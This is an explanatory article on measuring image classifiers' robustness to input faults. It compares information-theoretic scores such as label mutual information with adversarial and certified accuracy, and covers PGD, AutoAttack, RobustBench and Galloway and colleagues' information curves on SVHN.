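# Information-theoretic measures of a classifier's tolerance to input faults, and whether they can replace adversarial accuracy

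## Input faults and the quantities used to score tolerance to them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph of a house number to one of the ten digits, or an e-mail to "spam" or "not spam". Modern classifiers learn their rule from labelled examples and must then apply it to inputs that may be noisy, tilted, blurred or deliberately altered. The usual measure of how well they cope is adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under every alteration an attacker is allowed to make. Certified accuracy is stricter and counts only the inputs for which this can be proved. Information-theoretic measures score either how much the output still reveals about the correct class as the input gets worse, or how much the output changes. Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an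 Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, proposed a measure of the first kind and argued that it represents a model's robustness better than the error rate under attacks of one fixed size.

The classifier computes a score for every class, usually scaled so that the scores add up to one, and then predicts the class with the highest score. For a photograph of a 7, the scores might be 0.70 for "7", 0.25 for "1" and a total of 0.05 for the other eight digits. The classifier then predicts "7", and most users never see the scores.

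### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

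In the example of the 7, dirt on the lens is a fault. It changes the numbers inside the network, and the scores come out at 0.50 for "7" and 0.45 for "1". That is an error, but a user who sees only the digit doesn't notice it because the answer is still 7. With a little more dirt, "1" scores higher than "7" and the system outputs a 1, which is a failure. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach the output, and that one system's failure is a fault for the next. A broken camera is an external fault for the classifier that receives its images, and a wrong label is an external fault for whatever brakes or steers based on it.

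In this vocabulary, fault tolerance means avoiding failures in the presence of faults, and robustness means dependability with respect to external faults. An external fault can do harm only where the system already has a vulnerability, which Avižienis and colleagues count as an internal fault. A doctored image that fools a classifier therefore involves two faults, the doctoring and whatever in the learned weights allows it to work. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by the system's intended function, which the written specification may describe badly. A model learned from examples may have hardly any written specification, and people disagree about what counts as tolerance.

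### Internal faults and input faults

Early work on fault tolerance in neural networks concerned damage inside the network. Researchers hoped that a computation spread over many units would survive the loss of a few. In *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, Carter, Rudolph and Nucci (1989) put faults into the weights of a trained CMAC network, a type designed by Albus. Settings that made the network generalize more also made it less sensitive to lost weights, but more sensitive to weights stuck at saturation.

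In *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, Judd and Munro (1992) trained small networks to pass one of eight symbols through a layer of 30 hidden units. During training, they made randomly selected units misfire by flipping the sign of their output. Networks trained with more misfiring performed better when units misfired in testing. In similar networks, the internal patterns for different symbols had also moved further apart, like the codewords of an error-correcting code, which are far enough apart that a few wrong bits do not turn one into another.

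Researchers still study internal faults, now mostly in hardware. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes bit flips in stored weights, which persist from one input to the next, from bit flips in stored intermediate results, which are overwritten when the network processes the next input. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) examines weights stuck permanently at zero or one, a common defect in chips built from memristors.

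A network that tolerates internal faults does not necessarily tolerate bad inputs, and improving one kind of tolerance may even reduce the other. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (Duddu, Pillai and colleagues, 2019) reports that training on adversarially altered images lowered a network's tolerance of units and weights stuck at zero. However, it measures fault tolerance by the gap between training and test accuracy, which is a proxy for tolerance of damage, so the result is weaker than it sounds.

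Galloway and colleagues argued that an assessment of the whole system has to treat the input as a source of external faults, because many applications need predictable behaviour on any input. This is consistent with the older terminology of Avižienis and colleagues, who list noisy input lines among the natural external faults and define an attack as a malicious external fault. An input fault is therefore any departure of the input from what the system was meant to receive, whether the cause is chance, circumstance or an attacker.

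### Kinds of input fault

Pictures of house numbers, which Galloway and colleagues used for their tests, supply an example of each kind.

Random noise is the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. Testers simulate it by adding an independent random amount to every pixel, regardless of what the picture shows.

Systematic distortion alters the whole image according to some rule. A tilted camera rotates the digit, and a badly focused one blurs it. Galloway and colleagues rotated their images by at most 30 degrees, because further rotation pushed many of the informative pixels out of the frame.

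A deliberate perturbation is a change that an attacker designs to cause a wrong answer. The "basic iterative method" shifts the pixels in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the true class. An image of a 7 may still look like a 7 to a person long after the predicted class has become 1.

A meaningless input doesn't belong to any class. The researchers made such "fooling" images by starting from pure noise and applying the same iterative method until the classifier classified the image as a chosen digit with full confidence. For one of their two models, the resulting images still looked mostly like noise to people.

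The severity of a fault might be measured by the standard deviation of the noise, the angle of rotation or the norm (overall size) of the change to the pixels, depending on the kind of fault. No common scale covers them all. Galloway and colleagues used a signal-to-noise ratio for changes to pixel values and a different unit for smooth warping of the image, and acknowledged that it is unclear how to convert the second into the first.

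A fault can also change the correct label. House-number pictures often include neighbouring digits, so a shift of a few pixels can move a different digit into the centre. Meaningless input has no correct label, so scores that compare predictions with true classes cannot assess how a classifier handles it. A classifier should respond to such input with low confidence.

### From a confusion matrix to bits

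A confusion matrix is a table of counts with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the total. *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful* (Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno, 2014) uses the whole table. Dividing every cell by the total gives an estimate of the joint probability of each pair of true and predicted class, from which one can compute how much information the predictions carry.

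The computation needs two quantities. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For the true class Y it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of inputs in class y. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Ten equally common digits have log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, which is the uncertainty about a photograph's digit before anyone runs the classifier. The conditional entropy H(Y|T) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who has learned the predicted class T. To obtain it, take all the inputs that received the same prediction, compute the entropy of their true classes, and average over the predictions in proportion to how often each occurs. Mutual information is the difference:

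I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T).

The label information is the mutual information I(T;Y) between the predicted class T and the true class Y. It is zero when T and Y are independent, and it equals H(Y), the entropy of the true class, when T determines Y.

Suppose that a test set holds 9,000 photographs, 900 of each digit, and that the classifier gets 90% of every digit right and spreads its mistakes evenly. The row for true 7s then has 810 in the column for 7 and 10 in each of the nine other columns, and every other row follows the same pattern. Before seeing any prediction one faces 3.322 bits of uncertainty. Someone who has learned the prediction still does not know two things. One is whether the prediction is right, and a 90-to-10 chance has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The other is which of nine digits is the true one if the prediction is wrong. That question is worth log₂ 9 = 3.170 bits, but it arises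 only one time in ten, so it contributes 0.317. Hence

I(T;Y) = 3.322 − 0.469 − 0.317 = 2.536,

or about 2.54 bits.

Galloway and colleagues measured about 2.50 bits of mutual information for a real classifier with 90% accuracy on undamaged house numbers. Some digits are more common than others in that data set, and H(Y) for the full test set is 3.2 bits, so roughly 0.70 bits of uncertainty remained, compared with 0.79 in the invented case. A lower figure is expected, because 0.79 bits is the most that can remain with ten classes and 90% accuracy, and mistakes that favour particular wrong digits leave less. Some of the gap may also come from the sample size, since the measurement used 1,000 images and small samples tend to inflate estimates of mutual information.

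A classifier can also have high accuracy without providing any information about the label. If nine tenths of the test photographs show a 1, a program that always answers "1" has 90% accuracy and zero label information. Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno prefer information-based scores because of such cases, but they recommend them only where the rate of wrong answers is not the main concern, for instance where the classifier is one component of a larger diagnostic system. Their argument does not apply if each wrong answer does harm by itself.

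### What a damaged input no longer contains

One theorem limits every classifier that has to work from a damaged input. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, state it for images: if a program turns an image X into something else, Z, without access to the label Y, then I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y). Let X be the damaged photograph. Z can then be a cleaned-up version of it, a layer of numbers inside the network or the final prediction, and the conclusion is the same. No computation on a damaged input can restore information about the label that the damage removed. (The theorem does not limit the damage itself. An attacker who consults the true label while altering the picture can write information about that label into the pixels.)

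Consistent with the theorem, removing noise from the inputs does not help an ideal classifier, but it can help a real one. Turgeman and Tirer prove for two classes that processing the inputs never improves the accuracy of a classifier that always picks the most probable class using the true probabilities. Real classifiers have to estimate those probabilities from a limited number of examples. To test such classifiers, Turgeman and Tirer added noise to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a network either on the noisy pictures or on pictures cleaned by a separate denoising program. Denoising lowered the error rate, though the benefit faded for very small and very large training sets. The noisy picture still contained at least as much information about the label as the cleaned one, as the theorem requires, but a network trained on few examples extracts only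 part of that information, and cleaning makes more of it usable. A low value of I(T;Y) can therefore mean either that the fault destroyed the information or that the classifier failed to extract it.

Suppose a faulty camera replaces one in four photographs of digits with a black frame, regardless of the digit, and the rest show the digit clearly. If the ten digits are equally common, the pictures contain three quarters of 3.32 bits, or 2.49 bits, of information about the digit, and no classifier's predictions can carry more. A classifier that reads every clear photograph correctly and guesses a digit at random for each black frame is right 77.5% of the time, and its predictions carry 1.84 bits. If it can answer "cannot tell" for the black frames instead, its accuracy falls to 75% because it no longer makes any correct guesses, but its predictions carry the full 2.49 bits. Accuracy and label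 information therefore disagree about whether the change made the classifier more tolerant of the fault.

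## Adversarial accuracy and certified accuracy

The faulty camera in the last example blacked out photographs regardless of the digit, whereas an attacker searches for a change to each picture that makes the classifier fail on it.

### Average over inputs, worst case over perturbations

The formal definition of adversarial accuracy starts from a threat model, the set Δ of perturbations that the attacker may add to an input. Most tests allow every perturbation whose norm is at most ε. For an image, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any colour value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common threat model for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the attacker may raise or lower every colour value of every pixel by up to eight levels.

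For test images x₁, …, xₙ with true classes y₁, …, yₙ and a classifier f that returns a class, adversarial accuracy is

A = (1/n) Σᵢ min_{δ∈Δ} 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ].

The term 1[…] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum takes the worst case, so a single allowed perturbation that causes an error reduces the image's contribution to zero, however many others are harmless. The sum then averages over images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) gives the same definition in words. Because the attacker may leave the image unchanged, adversarial accuracy never exceeds ordinary accuracy. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and 200 of those each have an allowed perturbation that causes an error, A is 70%.

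The formula compares the new prediction with the original true class. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) lists two other conventions. One compares the new prediction with the old one, so altering a misread 7 until the classifier reads it correctly would count as a successful attack. The other compares the new prediction with the true class of the altered image, which differs from the original class only when the perturbation changes what the image shows. For accurate classifiers and small perturbations, all three conventions give nearly the same result.

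Computing A exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If each can take up to 17 values (eight levels up, eight down, or no change), the number of allowed images has about 3,780 digits. Some methods avoid trying every image, but Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method has a running time that stays manageable as networks grow.

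Testers therefore run an attack, a program that searches for a harmful perturbation. Running the classifier once is enough to confirm any perturbation the attack finds, but the attack may miss some that exist. The share of images the classifier still gets right under attack is thus an upper bound on A for that test set.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, derived it from a statement of what a robust classifier should achieve:

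min_θ E[ max_{δ∈Δ} L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. The attacker maximises the loss rather than the number of errors because the error count stays flat until the prediction flips, and a flat function gives no direction to follow.

Under an ℓ∞ budget the attack runs as follows:

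1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for every number whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every number by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set by clipping any number that has moved more than ε from its original value.
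5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, and then see which class the classifier predicts.

One round is x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sgn(∇L)), where Π is the clipping. For example, with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, the random start might move a colour value from 100 to 103. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which is clipped to 108. It stays there until the gradient changes sign. The basic iterative method that Galloway and colleagues used is the same procedure without the random start.

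Adversarial accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the attack used to measure it. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8 levels. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after a single full-size step, 50.0% after seven small steps and 45.8% after twenty. All three attacked figures are upper bounds on the network's accuracy under the worst possible attack within that budget, and only the lowest is of much use.

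They also had some reason to think that a longer search for adversarial perturbations would gain little. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, it ended at many different perturbations with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated perturbations with much higher loss might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own kind of network, whose measured accuracy fell by only a few more percentage points under later, stronger attacks, but the accuracy of other networks fell far more.

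### AutoAttack and RobustBench

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many of the failures partly to PGD's fixed step size and partly to its usual loss, the cross-entropy. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. When that probability is extremely close to 1, the computed gradient rounds to zero and the attack stops moving. A designer can cause this by multiplying the network's raw class scores by a large constant, which doesn't change any of its predictions.

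The substitute loss does not change when all the scores are multiplied by the same positive number. It is the negative of the true class's score minus the highest other score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. With raw scores of 6 for "7", 4 for "1" and 1 for "4", the loss for a true 7 is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4, and it stays −0.4 if every score is a thousand times larger. On one network, the apparent accuracy under an improved PGD attack was 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss and 41.16% with the new loss.

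The improved PGD also sets its own step size, starting at twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or if the best value has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far.

AutoAttack combines this method with two older attacks. It runs the improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss, then again with a version of the new loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. Next it runs FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and finally Square Attack, a random search that uses the classifier's output scores but no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. Combining the attacks helps because they fail in different cases. Against one network, FAB left accuracy unchanged at 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%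 and the full ensemble to 18.50%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks with deterministic outputs and measured lower adversarial accuracy than the original papers reported in every case but one, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. In 13 cases the accuracy fell by more than ten points. One defence dropped from 66.9% to 26.93% and another from 31.4% to zero. Some of the original figures came from subsets of the test set, but sampling cannot explain drops of that size.

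RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack under fixed threat models. In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 stood at 65.87%, and a network with ordinary training scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.00% under attack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed the leaderboard in July 2026 and listed the most robust model in each category:

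| Data set | Threat model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Measured adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes, larger photographs) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these records are about two years old. The ℓ∞ leaders are also less accurate on unperturbed images than the best conventional models, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet, roughly 6 and 12 points higher.

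### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy approaches A from below. An input counts only if the classifier gets it right and a proof shows that no perturbation in Δ changes the answer. Every input with such a proof is truly robust, and every truly robust input survives every attack. For the same classifier, test images and threat model it follows that

certified accuracy ≤ A ≤ measured adversarial accuracy.

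(Some methods add random noise to the input and prove their result only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, and the left-hand inequality then holds with that confidence.)

Suppose a classifier has a certified accuracy of 40% and a measured adversarial accuracy of 55%. Out of 1,000 images, 400 are proven robust and 450 are misclassified, either before or after the attack. The other 150 are unresolved because either the prover was too weak to certify them or the attack was too weak to break them, so the true score may lie anywhere from 40% to 55%. A better attack might break 100 of these images and lower the measured score to 45% without any change to the classifier.

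The gap can also make it unclear which of two classifiers is more robust. Suppose a rival has a certified accuracy of 45% and a measured adversarial accuracy of 50%. The leaderboard, which uses measured accuracy, ranks the first classifier higher, 55% to 50%, but a ranking by certified accuracy puts the rival ahead, 45% to 40%. The first classifier is better if all 150 of its undecided images are robust, and the rival is better if none of them are.

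Certified accuracy and adversarial accuracy are sometimes close. Croce and Hein tested a network trained for provable robustness on MNIST handwritten digits. Its certified accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its robustness was unknown for at most 64 of the 10,000 test digits. But Croce and colleagues found that certificates often understate robustness considerably, especially for networks that weren't trained with certification in mind, so RobustBench reports only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

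### Dependence on the attack

The most common criticism of adversarial accuracy is that the published number depends as much on the attack as on the classifier. A weak attack makes any network look more robust than it is, and some defences weaken the attack without making the network more robust, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, a classifier might first round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 20. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded image, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to choose a perturbation. A change of eight levels can still make many values round to a different multiple, and the right combination of these changes may make the classifier mistake a 7 for a 1.

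*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three ways a defence can produce such "obfuscated" gradients. It can make them non-existent or wrong, as the rounding does, add randomness so that they differ from one run to the next, or chain so many rounds of computation that they vanish or explode. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) developed an attack technique for each type and circumvented seven of the nine defences they took from one leading conference.

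The response, also modelled on their work, is to adapt the attack to the defence. If the defence uses rounding, the attacker can compute gradients as though the rounding step were absent, then test the result on the real classifier. If it uses randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Croce and Hein lowered the score of one randomised defence from a reported 52.8% to 26.3% by averaging 20 gradients at each step.

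Adaptive attacks are a good way to test a defence, but they make adversarial accuracy less objective, because the score depends partly on the tester's skill and patience. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the paper concluded that such attacks cannot be automated.

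To deal with this difficulty, RobustBench excludes classifiers with zero gradients, random outputs or an optimisation loop inside, since such defences often defeat standard attacks without much real gain in robustness. It also reports both the AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, and flags results that look unreliable. Automated checks can help identify such results. One check in *Auto-ART* (2026) caught 11 of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients, although with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

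Measuring in bits instead of percentages would not remove this weakness. If a tester computes label information on images altered by a weak attack, the result describes those images and provides little evidence about the ones a stronger attack would have found.

### One norm and one budget

Two perturbations can look equally slight to a person and differ greatly in norm, and a network trained against one norm may do badly against another. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value by half the brightness range, about 127 levels, while the usual ℓ∞ limit is eight levels. Shifting all 3,072 values by eight levels stays within the ℓ∞ limit but gives an ℓ2 norm of 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, so robustness to one set does not establish whether a network is robust to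 the perturbations found only in the other. For ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, *Auto-ART* reports an average worst-case gap across norms of 23.5 percentage points.

Certificates have the same limit. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues whose changes exceed the certified norm bound but are hardly visible to people. The classifier gives a wrong answer, and the certification procedure still issues a certificate for it.

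Adversarial accuracy depends just as much on the choice of budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one network design, trained against ten-step PGD, scored 46.95% under AutoAttack at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Testing at a single budget can also hide differences between models. On CIFAR-100, two fast training methods scored 22.68% and 22.93% at 8/255, but 0% and 3.46% at 32/255.

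The definition allows more than one norm or budget. Δ can be any set, including the union of several norm balls, and a tester can repeat the measurement at ten budgets and plot the curve. Budgets have a natural ceiling, because an attacker who may change every value by half the brightness range can turn any picture uniformly grey, as Mądry and colleagues point out. Galloway and colleagues rightly object to relying on the error rate at one fixed size of attack, but plotting adversarial accuracy against fault severity addresses their objection without any information theory. Information measures need some further advantage to justify replacing adversarial accuracy.

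### Cost

Measuring ordinary accuracy takes one run of the classifier per image. With the settings that Croce and Hein published, AutoAttack takes 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries on each image that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. The current CIFAR-10 leader has 7,528 such images out of 10,000, so a single entry in the table takes about 14 million gradient steps and 38 million queries. Each extra norm or perturbation budget adds more computation.

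In practice, researchers shorten the evaluation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and left out the FAB attack, and its scores were about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench. This error is tolerable for most purposes, but the top scores on a leaderboard can differ by less.

Faster proxies for adversarial accuracy also exist. In *Auto-ART*, a screening score named RDI ranked ten models much as AutoAttack did, with a rank correlation of 0.82, which corresponds to the same order for about 41 of the 45 possible pairs. Screening was about 30 times faster. A tester can use such a proxy to discard weak models and run the full attack only on the rest. An information measure could be useful in the same role even if it never replaced adversarial accuracy, but it would save no time if computing it required attacked images.

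### Kinds of error

Adversarial accuracy counts all errors equally, even though losing a genuine e-mail in the spam folder usually does more harm than letting an advertisement into the inbox. It also doesn't show which errors an attacker can cause, or whether the errors follow a pattern that someone using the classifier's output could correct.

A small change to the formula meets the first part of the objection. Each pair of true class and predicted class is given a penalty, and the minimum over right and wrong is replaced with the maximum penalty that an allowed perturbation can cause. The average over images is then a worst-case penalty, and adversarial accuracy is the special case in which every error has the same penalty. Testers can also run targeted attacks, which try to force a particular wrong class, and report how often each succeeds.

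The pattern of mistakes under attack is harder to assess because the attacker largely chooses it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted attacks on images at several resolutions, using the ℓ2 norm. Forcing a chosen class took only a little more distortion than causing any error, and the difference shrank as the images got larger. If an untargeted attack turns most 7s into 1s, it may only be because 1 was the nearest wrong class. Another attacker could spread the same 7s over all the other digits with slightly larger changes. A confusion matrix from one attack records the errors that attack happened to produce, so any score computed from the matrix also depends on the attack used.

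### What a replacement must preserve

Adversarial accuracy has three properties that any replacement should keep. The most important is that it measures the worst case over faults. A classifier can score very well on average over random perturbations even if an attacker could cause an error on every image with one small perturbation.

Labels must also keep a fixed meaning. A classifier that labels every 7 as "1" and every 1 as "7" is perfectly consistent, and someone who knew about the swap could undo it. But the machine that reads the house number doesn't correct for the swap, so it goes to the wrong house. Anyone proposing a replacement for adversarial accuracy must either count those answers as failures or specify who will correct them.

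Finally, a robustness measure has to be comparable across models. Adversarial accuracy is a share of the same images under the same threat model, and its true value depends only on the classifier's decisions. Multiplying all the raw class scores by a thousand doesn't change that value, although it can make a badly chosen attack fail. A measure computed from the class scores or the network's internal activations can change under such a rescaling, so two models with identical decisions could receive different robustness ratings.

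## The information a prediction carries about the true label as faults grow

Adversarial accuracy at one budget doesn't show how the classifier behaves at half or twice that budget. At a 2018 workshop on security in machine learning, Galloway and colleagues presented a score that covers the whole range. They increased each fault from almost nothing until it overwhelmed the image, and at every step they computed the label information I(T;Y), the number of bits of information the predicted class carries about the true class. A plot of label information against fault severity is an information curve. The idea comes from safety engineering, where performance should decline gradually as faults get worse, for many kinds of fault.

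### The severity axis

For faults that change pixel values, Galloway and colleagues measured severity by a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels,

SNR = 20 log₁₀(1 + ‖x‖/‖δ‖),

where ‖x‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the image and ‖δ‖ that of the perturbation. High values mean mild faults. A perturbation one hundredth the size of the image gives 40.1 dB, one tenth gives 20.8 dB, and a perturbation as large as the image gives 6.0 dB. The usual engineering formula lacks the "1 +" and turns negative when the noise outweighs the signal. This version never goes below 0 dB, which it approaches as the perturbation grows without limit.

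The signal-to-noise ratio depends on how the tester prepares the images. Galloway and colleagues converted the photographs to greyscale, subtracted each image's average brightness and scaled the data to unit variance. Without the subtraction, a bright photograph has a larger norm than a dark one of the same digit. If the average brightness equals one standard deviation, the norm is √2 times what it would be after subtraction, so the ratio for the same small perturbation is about 3 dB higher, although the digit is no easier to read.

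The researchers also ran the basic iterative method in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions and found that the ℓ∞ version needed more distortion to do the same damage. They attributed this to the ℓ∞ constraint being less efficient against non-linear models. A simpler explanation is that they plotted distortion in the ℓ2 norm, which only the ℓ2 version is designed to keep small.

### Two versions of one network

Galloway and colleagues trained a four-layer network with about 181,000 adjustable parameters on the Street View House Numbers data set (SVHN). They trained it for 50 passes through the data, once with weight decay and once without, and drew the curves from a random sample of 1,000 test images.

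Weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the size of the weights. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, explain its effect using a two-class linear classifier. An image's raw score is ‖w‖d, where ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights and d is the image's distance from the class boundary. Doubling all the parameters doubles every score without moving the boundary. For an image on the correct side, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−‖w‖d)). At a distance of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the weights have norm 1 and 0.007 if they have norm 5.

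With large weights, a correctly classified image adds almost nothing to the loss even when it lies close to the boundary, so training does little to move the boundary away from it. Because the penalty keeps the weights small, these images still add to the loss, and the boundary tends to end up farther from them. An attacker then needs a larger perturbation to push an image across it.

Both versions of the network faced random pixel noise (white noise), rotations, translations and the two versions of the iterative attack. They also faced ADef, an algorithm that bends the image smoothly by moving its pixels along a field of small arrows, and the fooling images described earlier. For the iterative attack there were three objectives:

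- Misclassification: any wrong digit will do.
- Fixed target: each digit has one assigned wrong digit. A 0 should become a 1, a 1 should become a 2, and so on up to 9, which should become a 0.
- All targets: the attack steers each digit towards every one of the nine wrong digits.

### Accuracy at zero and information above zero

On undamaged images, the network with weight decay was right 90% of the time, and its predictions carried about 2.50 bits of information about the true label. The network without weight decay reached 94% and about 2.75 bits. The bits add little to the percentages here, because the difference in accuracy roughly accounts for the 0.25-bit difference in information. If mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong digits, 0.79 bits of uncertainty about the label would remain at 90% accuracy and 0.52 at 94%, a difference of 0.27 bits.

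White noise did the least harm. Information stayed close to its initial level until the signal-to-noise ratio was very low, and then information and accuracy fell together. The deliberate attacks reduced accuracy to zero under all three objectives, but information ended above zero in each case.

Under the fixed-target attack, information fell and then rose to its maximum, H(Y), while accuracy was zero. The network classified every 2 as a "3" and every 3 as a "4", and mutual information does not depend on the names of the classes, so no uncertainty about the true label remained. Galloway and colleagues took this to mean that the images had become legitimate members of the target class. Under the all-targets attack, information dropped to zero and then rose to about 0.2 bits for both networks. Under the misclassification attack on the network with weight decay, it fell and then rose slightly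 once the ratio was below about 20 dB.

Much of this follows from the attacker's instructions. Suppose that the ten digits are equally common, that a share a of the images still gets the right prediction, and that every other image has reached the digit the attacker wanted. Write h(a) for the entropy of a chance of a against 1 − a. For the fixed-target attack,

I(T;Y) = log₂ 10 − h(a),

because someone who sees the prediction only has to work out whether that image has crossed over. For the all-targets attack, one also has to work out which of nine digits an image that has crossed over came from:

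I(T;Y) = log₂ 10 − h(a) − (1 − a) log₂ 9.

| Accuracy | Information, fixed target (bits) | Information, all targets (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 90% | 2.85 | 2.54 |
| 50% | 2.32 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 2.85 | 0.00 |
| 0% | 3.32 | 0.15 |

Both formulas depend on the network only through its accuracy, so in this idealised case the information curve for a targeted attack is the accuracy curve on a different vertical scale. This also explains why the information rises again under the all-targets attack. At 10% accuracy, the predictions are no better than blind guesses and carry no information about the true digit. Below 10%, they become informative again, because a prediction that is never right rules out one of the ten digits.

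The final level of 0.15 bits is an upper limit. When accuracy reaches zero, each true digit leads to the nine wrong predictions equally often, so H(T|Y) = log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. Ten possible predictions have an entropy H(T) of at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Mutual information is the same in both directions, hence

I(T;Y) = H(T) − H(T|Y) ≤ log₂(10/9) = 0.15 bits.

The exact value is slightly lower because some digits are more common than others in SVHN. Galloway and colleagues reported "approximately 0.2 bits" and correctly noted that the level did not depend on the model.

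### Small-sample bias

The extra 0.05 bits could come from the size of the sample. Even if predictions had nothing to do with the true digits, the counts in a finite confusion matrix would look slightly related by chance, so estimates of mutual information run too high on average. The Miller–Madow correction, a standard approximation, says that an entropy estimated from N samples is too low by about (m − 1)/2N nats, where m is the number of possible outcomes and a nat is 1.44 bits. Mutual information equals the entropy of the true classes plus that of the predictions minus that of the pairs. With ten true classes, ten predictions and 100 pairs, the errors combine to (99 − 9 − 9)/2N = 81/2N nats. For 1,000 images the bias is

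81 / (2 × 1,000 × ln 2) = 0.058,

or about 0.06 bits.

At the end of the all-targets attack, the ten diagonal cells of the matrix are empty. The remaining 90 pairs give a bias of 71/(2N) nats, or 0.05 bits, which added to 0.15 bits gives 0.20. This explanation assumes that each image received one randomly chosen target. If the attack sent every image to all nine wrong digits, the rows of the matrix would be exactly even, this bias would vanish, and the reported 0.2 would be 0.15 rounded up.

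A bias of 0.06 bits hardly matters near the top of the curve, but at the bottom it is more than a third of the value being estimated. A small positive estimate there is therefore not evidence that any information survived. Testing more images reduces the bias, which is inversely proportional to the sample size and would be 0.006 bits for 10,000 images. Chance also adds errors in both directions. With 1,000 images and 90% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy is about one percentage point, which corresponds to roughly 0.06 bits of information.

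### The depth of the dip

Galloway and colleagues compared the two networks using the fixed-target attack. From the undamaged images to the lowest point of the curve, information fell by about 0.50 bits with weight decay and about 0.75 bits without it. Both the fall and the recovery were also more gradual with weight decay. The researchers considered the smaller drop an advantage of weight decay.

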